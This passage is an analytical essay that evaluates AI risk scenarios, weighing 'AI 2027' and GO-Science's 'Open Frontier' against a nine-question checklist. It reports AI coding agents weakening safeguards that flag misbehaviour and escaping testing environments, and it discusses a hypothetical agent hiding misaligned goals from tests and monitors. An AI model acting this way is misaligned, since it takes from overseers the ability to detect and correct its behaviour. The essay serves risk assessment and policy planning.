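In a hypothetical case, 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. Each attempt has three steps, with a 50, 40 and 25 percent chance of success if the earlier steps succeed, so 5 percent of attempts succeed. That makes 10 successful attacks a year, and at $20 million each, the damage is $200 million. If AI raises the chance of success at the last step from 25 to 50 percent, the damage doubles to $400 million. If AI also doubles the number of groups, the damage reaches $800 million. A government can then see that making the last step harder would cancel the increase in the success rate but not the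 increase in the number of groups.

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each number. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from these ranges, which can produce a result such as "a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". Murray and colleagues also have experts estimate how each number would change if an AI system reached a given benchmark score, so they can update the estimate when a new test result comes in. They prefer numbers partly because numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals hardly change, people will notice the error, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any outcome.

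A workshop of 22 experts discussed how far this can go. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current models treat their numbers as independent, although AI systems that are good at one step of an attack are probably good at the others. This can matter a great deal. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts can't tell whether an AI system would succeed at each 20 percent or 80 percent of the time. If the three uncertainties are independent, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If the system is either good at all three steps or bad at all three, it is

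(0.2³ + 0.8³) / 2 = 26 percent.

The estimates for the individual steps are the same, but the risk has more than doubled.

Another approach, a Bayesian network, represents such connections directly in a diagram of causes, where the probability of each factor depends on the factors leading to it. But a factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) separate probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that the available data justified so much detail, which can make an estimate look more accurate than it is.

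A model adds up the damage only from the scenarios someone chose to include, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current totals are minimum estimates. Such a total can help a government compare two precautions, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. Calling the total a minimum also assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

Engineers can check flood models against past floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened that could be used to check the totals. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share. One model might put the yearly damage at $2 billion and another at $20 billion, but if faster software updates prevent more harm than extra customer checks in both, a government choosing between the two measures can choose the updates. The agreement is weaker evidence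 if the models rely on the same experts or leave out the same scenarios.

### Storylines in climate science

Some climate scientists have moved away from probabilities for certain questions, even though they have far more data than anyone studying AI takeover. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach in which researchers work out a physically consistent account of how a past or possible event unfolds, without estimating how likely it is. *Assembling the climate story* dates the approach to around 2010.

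Climate models share some of their errors, so the fraction of models that predict a result is not a reliable probability. Averaging their predictions can also mislead. If half the models predict 20 percent more winter rain in a region and half predict 20 percent less, the average is no change, which none of them predicts. Two storylines, one wet and one dry, would be more useful to someone designing a reservoir.

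Shepherd and colleagues give the example of a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and then a warm front brought very moist air. Rain and melting snow ran down the valleys together, and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Researchers can ask what the same winds would do in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture, so more rain would fall. If they came in winter, the frozen ground would absorb less rain, making the flood worse, but the colder snow would melt less easily, making it milder. Scientists can investigate each of these conditional claims without predicting when those winds will return.

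The method separates what scientists understand well from what they don't. They are much surer that warm air holds more moisture than they are about how storm tracks will shift, so they take the winds as given and calculate the effect of the warmth. An AI scenario could similarly take the theft of a model as given and work out how many copies the thief could run. The comparison is weaker for what happens next, because no law of physics determines how a company or a government would respond to the theft.

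New York's experience with Hurricane Sandy shows both the value and the limits of such stories. Official studies from 1995 onwards described how a hurricane could flood the subway. Yet in 2009 the city opened a new station at South Ferry, costing about $550 million, with no serious flood protection. Sandy flooded it in 2012, and repairs cost about as much as the station had. But the transit authority knew from the studies which tunnels were likely to flood, so it removed signal equipment from them before the storm. Most of the subway was running again within a week instead of perhaps a month.

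Moving the equipment was cheap enough to justify without knowing the odds, but protecting the station was a harder choice. Protection that cost a tenth as much as the repairs would have been worth buying only if the chance of such a flood during the station's lifetime was above about 10 percent, and no one can tell that from a storyline alone. A probability might not have persuaded the city either. Shepherd and colleagues note that people tend to underrate dangers they have never experienced, even when they have accurate figures.

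### Which decisions need probabilities

The best argument against giving probabilities is that people trust numbers too easily. A probability that reflects ignorance rather than a record of past events can create what *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* calls an "illusion of objectivity". If 20 experts guess that AI has a 5 percent chance of escaping human control by 2030, a newspaper may report the figure as the government's forecast, and few readers will ask how the experts came up with it.

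But readers can misread a scenario without a probability just as badly. RCP8.5 had no probability attached, and many people implied it was likely by calling it "business as usual". A government also has to weigh scenarios when it decides how to spend money. If it buys the retraining scheme, it has acted as though large-scale displacement were likely enough to justify the cost, even if nobody wrote down a probability.

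Probabilities matter most when preparing for one future leaves less money to prepare for another. A hospital testing whether it can work without computers needs only a scenario in which the computers fail. A ministry choosing between retraining workers and defending against cyberattacks has to compare likelihoods, but it may not need precise ones. If retraining pays for itself only when the chance of job displacement is above one in three, the ministry can reject it when experts' estimates run from 5 to 20 percent. If the estimates run from 10 to 60 percent, the ministry should see the whole range, because an average of 35 percent would make a close decision look settled.

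GO-Science could provide such ranges without giving a probability to any of its five stories. It already groups the stories by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Unlike the stories themselves, these three outcomes don't overlap, so their probabilities can add up to 100 percent. They also depend much less on what the UK government does, since most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. The experts who help choose the scenarios could each estimate the three probabilities before reading the finished stories, and GO-Science could publish the spread of their answers with the date.

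## Applying the standards to a takeover story and a misuse story

Readers can apply the standards for purpose, mechanism, possibility and planning to a new scenario by asking nine questions. The list is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Purpose: has the author said what the scenario is for, and which parts are forecasts, explanation or illustration?
2. Mechanism: does the author name the causes of the outcome in enough detail for somebody to check them?
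3. Difference-makers: can a reader tell which features the outcome depends on?
4. Possibility: what grade of possibility does the author claim (coherent, consistent with what is known, supported step by step, or likely), and does the evidence reach it?
5. Probability: is there a probability for the whole family of stories, or a reason for giving none?
6. Decision: would taking the scenario seriously change what somebody does?
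7. Rivals: does the scenario come with others that have different causes or a different outcome?
8. Indicators: did the author name in advance something observable that would count for or against the mechanism?
9. Revisions: has the author kept a public record of errors and changes?

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because the first answer determines how much the others matter. An honest list of corrections does not improve a story whose mechanism can't work, and a ministry running a one-day exercise can do without a probability.

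*AI 2027* does fairly well on the first question because it states that its goal is predictive accuracy, though it doesn't label its parts. It does better on the second because it contains two mechanisms that people can check. In one, AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. In the other, a system ends up with goals its makers didn't intend, their tests don't detect this, and they are reluctant to stop and investigate because they are in a close race.

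### AI systems that speed up AI research

The first mechanism works only if AI systems can do research tasks, their work makes AI as a whole improve faster, and the improved systems speed up research again. People often cite evidence for one of these conditions as if it supported all three.

The ability to do research tasks has good support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, studies the company's own coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

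OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This could matter a lot because success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose agents succeed at 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. If researchers raised the share of easy tasks from 5 to 43 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a doubled success rate may not mean that the agents' ability has doubled.

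It is harder to establish whether this work makes AI improve faster. The most direct study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

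By coincidence, 1.9 is also the factor by which AI speeds up software research at the end of 2026 in the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project. But METR's figure covers all progress, including progress that comes from using more computing power. If better software normally supplies half of all progress, and AI speeds up only that half by a factor *s*, then

overall speed-up = (1 + *s*) / 2.

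An overall factor of 1.9 therefore implies an *s* of 2.8, well ahead of the story's schedule. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate fell to 1.4, which implies an *s* of 1.8, about on schedule. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, implies an *s* of only 1.2, far behind schedule. The same study is thus compatible with the story's central mechanism being early, on time or late, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

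Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much labour the higher estimates would require. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as working time. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. After accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

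This is a lot to expect of the AI systems of 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt. Even if that work had taken people no time, the other 74 percent would have had to go three times as fast to reach even a fourfold speedup overall. It may have gone that fast, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but staff reports are weak evidence that it did. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them.

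The acceleration at Anthropic may instead have come from training models to reason at length. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started this kind of training. Few people would attribute that change to the agents of 2024, which were weak. The blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 jump was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar jump only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the new training later.

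METR had reasons for attributing most of the jump to AI, but outsiders can't weigh them because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can still test the explanations against Anthropic's later progress. If the new training explains the jump, progress should settle at about twice the old rate. If AI is doing the research and each gain speeds up the next, the rate should keep rising in 2027, to three or four times the old one. A steady rate wouldn't fully rule out this feedback, because harder problems could cancel it out, but it would mean that the scenario's year of explosive progress hadn't happened.

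Google DeepMind has given less consistent evidence. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) then reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

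Both statements can be true, because AI could be contributing a great deal while something else, such as the supply of new ideas, slows down and leaves the overall rate unchanged. The October report should count for more as evidence about speed, because it rests on a measured index and the interview gave only a general judgement. We also need to explain why the mechanism would work at one leading company and not at another. DeepMind may be using its agents differently, or the acceleration at Anthropic may have other causes.

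### What the fall in pretraining loss adds

In November OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), hoping that AI companies would adopt the measure for shared safety standards. METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), covers 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

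This looks like the moment in *AI 2027* when the curve bends, but loss is a poor guide to what AI systems can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite rapid progress in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. For the same reason, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, doubts that a limit on AI development should rest on loss alone.

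The reverse has also happened, with a break in loss that does not appear in two general measures of capability. To explain this mismatch, METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

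Even a real break may have a cause other than AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that it coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president said brought together the results of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then solved the problem and applied everything its human researchers had learned in the meantime. There is some evidence that both people and AI contributed. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's Codex agent helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

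A sudden fall in loss is expected under both accounts, so it gives little reason to favour either. Overall, the 2026 evidence supports the first link in the mechanism well and the second moderately, at one company. It doesn't yet show the third. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, but that is weaker evidence than seeing AI's gains compound.

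### Misalignment that nobody notices in time

None of these measurements is evidence for or against the second mechanism, because a company's research could go ten times as fast even if its AI systems did exactly what their developers wanted. Testing that mechanism means finding out whether AI systems act against their developers' wishes, whether the developers notice, and what they do about it when a rival is close behind.

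There is already some evidence for the first of these. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an incident report the company published on 20 October. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped from testing environments. These agents were working inside the company, which is also where the trouble starts in *AI 2027*. But an agent can get round a barrier merely because it blocks the agent's task, so the incidents don't show that these agents had lasting hidden goals like those of the story's Agent-4.

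They are also only the incidents that somebody noticed. A long list may mean that the systems often misbehave, that the monitoring is good, or both. The number of unnoticed incidents matters for the scenario, and published reports can't supply it. A company could estimate it by planting cases of misbehaviour and counting how many its monitors catch. Suppose they catch 90 of 100 planted cases. If they catch real cases at the same rate, then 80 known incidents imply about 89 in all, with 9 missed. But a system that hides its behaviour on purpose would be harder to catch than a planted case, so 9 would be a minimum.

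*AI 2027* names one observation that would count against this mechanism: AI systems that still reason in mostly faithful English when they first automate AI research. Researchers can test directly whether the reasoning is faithful by changing a model's written reasoning and checking whether its answer changes to match.

The evidence on competitive pressure is mixed. The February grading put the top American companies within two months of one another, which leaves them less time for caution than OpenBrain had. But they have not behaved entirely as they would in a pure race. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI later published its loss record, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of its position. The company also moved staff into safety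 work after a security incident in July, and contributions to that work grew by 77 percent between January and September.

A company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, and the September call came while OpenAI was describing how AI was speeding up its research. Stronger evidence would be a company that found a warning sign and paused, giving up its lead. Anthropic is a case to watch because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, to roughly double the best earlier rate. In early November, the company said it might "imminently" meet that threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning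 threshold by then.

Companies can disagree with their reviewers in good faith, so this doesn't show that competition distorted Anthropic's judgement. But it resembles the committee scene in the story, where people with an interest in continuing have to decide whether the warning is serious enough. The second mechanism is consistent with what is known so far, and some of its steps have happened. There is little direct evidence for or against its most important step, serious misalignment that tests miss.

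### The remaining questions for *AI 2027*

The race among American AI companies is now close enough to create competitive pressure without China, so the theft of Agent-2 seems to matter less to the story's outcome than it did in 2025. AI 2027 identifies one replaceable detail when it says that something else could take the place of "neuralese", but it leaves readers to work out most of the others.

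The scenario could also change a company's decision about when to test a model. Safety rules that apply only at public release would not stop Agent-4, which does its damage before any release. A company that takes the scenario seriously would test a model before using it for internal research. That precaution makes sense even if the events are expected five years later.

The record on indicators is uneven. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project listed what it would track: studies of how much AI speeds up research, the revenue and value of AI companies, the length of coding tasks that AI can do, and other benchmarks. These all concern the speed of AI progress, and none measures misalignment, although the catastrophe would require both. The project also expected that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. That expectation was sensible,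 and METR's range of estimates has borne it out.

### The misuse story in "Open Frontier"

"Open Frontier" is one of five scenarios in GO-Science's June 2026 set. GO-Science scores it 1 out of 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for security. In this scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts supply chains and computing power runs short. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheaper and nearly as good as the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. By 2030, American, European and Chinese developers compete closely, and Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe.

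The same openness helps people who want to do harm. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and its developer can't monitor how they use it. In the scenario, states and criminal groups launch frequent cyberattacks, attackers generally stay ahead of defenders, and the models' scientific knowledge could help someone cause serious harm. Some AI systems also escape their operators' control, but the misuse story doesn't depend on them.

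GO-Science clearly states that its purpose is to test policies, not to predict. The part of the mechanism that concerns safeguards is sound, but the claim that attackers stay ahead is weak. In "Slow Burn", another scenario in the set, AI is just as capable, but defenders mostly keep up because AI helps them find and fix security flaws and write safer software. Defenders in "Open Frontier" could presumably use the same tools. Western rules have little effect on Chinese models in the story, which explains why the models spread but not why defenders' fixes fail.

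Comparing the two scenarios can't show whether openness causes the damage, because they differ in more than access. In "Open Frontier", countries also cooperate less and people give AI more autonomy. To test this, a user would have to rewrite "Slow Burn" with open models and change nothing else.

The slowdown is a good candidate for a detail that the misuse doesn't need. People usually express the gap between open and closed models in months, but what an attacker can do depends on the gap in ability, which is roughly

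gap in ability = lag in time × speed of progress.

If the best models gain 12 points a year on some test and open models are four months behind, the gap is 4 points. If progress slows to 3 points a year and the lag stays the same, the gap shrinks to 1 point. So a slowdown helps bring about the near-equality in the story. If progress continues at full speed, an attacker still gets each new ability four months late, but those abilities are greater than they would be after a slowdown.

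That makes the scenario more relevant to 2026 than it first appears. There was little sign of the slowdown in 2026, but it isn't due until after 2028, and capable open models have already spread widely. The mid-2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions put downloadable Chinese models three to six months behind the leaders. GO-Science assumes a lag of around 18 months in "Transformation Economy", where two American companies dominate. On this point 2026 looks much more like "Open Frontier", though the lag in the particular skills that attackers need may be longer or shorter than the lag on general tests.

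The length of the lag affects what a government should do. Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in hospital software, and repairing that software takes 12 months. If the lag is 18 months, the hospitals finish before anyone can download a similar model, but if it is four months, they are exposed for eight. Strict controls on the companies with closed models would help only during those four months, so a minister who expects a short lag should spend more on repairing hospital software faster.

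GO-Science explains why it assigns its scenarios no likelihoods, but some of its findings bear on how likely they are. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which counts against a future in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier. It also expects widely available models that trail the leaders to spread. Their spread is enough for the misuse part of the scenario, so a planner might reasonably think the misuse much more likely than the rest of the scenario.

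### The two scenarios side by side

| Question | *AI 2027* | "Open Frontier", misuse strand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Partly met: the goal is prediction, but the parts carry no labels. | Met: GO-Science offers it as a test for policies. |
| Mechanism | Met: both causal chains are specific enough to investigate. | Partly met: it is clear why safeguards fail but not why defenders fall behind. |
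| Difference-makers | Partly met: the authors mark a few details as replaceable and leave the rest. | Not met: slow progress, open models and poor cooperation arrive together. |
| Possibility | Partly met: faster research has evidence at one company, but undetected misalignment has little. | Partly met: capable open models exist, but a lasting advantage for attackers is an assumption. |
| Probability | Partly met: the team publishes odds for dates, but the story has none for its family of takeovers. | Met: GO-Science explains why it gives none. |
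| Decision | Met: it favours testing models before a company uses them for its own research. | Met: it favours faster repairs over reliance on controls at a few companies. |
| Rivals | Partly met: the two endings share nearly all of their assumptions. | Met: four other scenarios accompany it, one with equally capable AI and better security. |
| Indicators | Partly met: the measures cover the speed of research much better than misalignment. | Not met: the story sets no threshold for the lag or for attacks that would count against it. |
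| Revisions | Met: the authors have published grades, including the 65 percent, and corrected their model. | Met: GO-Science published both its sets and explained what it changed. |

The two profiles suit different users. A department that wants to rehearse a wave of cyberattacks can use "Open Frontier" as it stands, but would learn little from waiting to see whether it comes true. *AI 2027* is more useful to someone trying to find out whether AI research is about to accelerate out of control, because it is followed by repeated updates on current expectations and how far off earlier ones were.

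### Where careful judges would disagree

Another judge could reasonably change several of these marks, partly because judges may disagree about what counts as the scenario. The list of things to track appeared ten months after *AI 2027*, so a judge who reads only the original story might give it a lower mark for indicators. A judge who includes everything the team has published since might give it a higher mark for probability.

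Another judge might weigh the evidence differently. A judge who trusts METR's unpublished reasons will think the speed-up of research is well supported, but one who finds nostalgebraist's explanation equally good will think it merely consistent with the facts. Judges could also disagree about whether GO-Science's reason for omitting probabilities is good enough. Because "partly met" is a wide category, two judges can both choose it and still disagree about how well a scenario meets the standard.

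Nobody has tested whether judges using this checklist would agree. Such a test would be simple to run. Several people would mark the same scenarios separately, and researchers would compare their marks with what chance would produce. A common measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges give the same mark on six of the nine questions, they agree 67 percent of the time. Judges who picked among the three marks at random would agree 33 percent of the time, so κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. An estimate from only nine questions would be very rough, so a proper test would need many scenarios.

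Judges can share a blind spot, so their agreement wouldn't make the checklist useful. Nobody has shown that the checklist leads to better decisions. To test this, researchers could take a scenario, remove a step that the outcome depends on, and give it to two groups of planners, only one of which has the checklist. If the group with the checklist found the missing step no more often than the other, the nine questions would be adding paperwork with little benefit.
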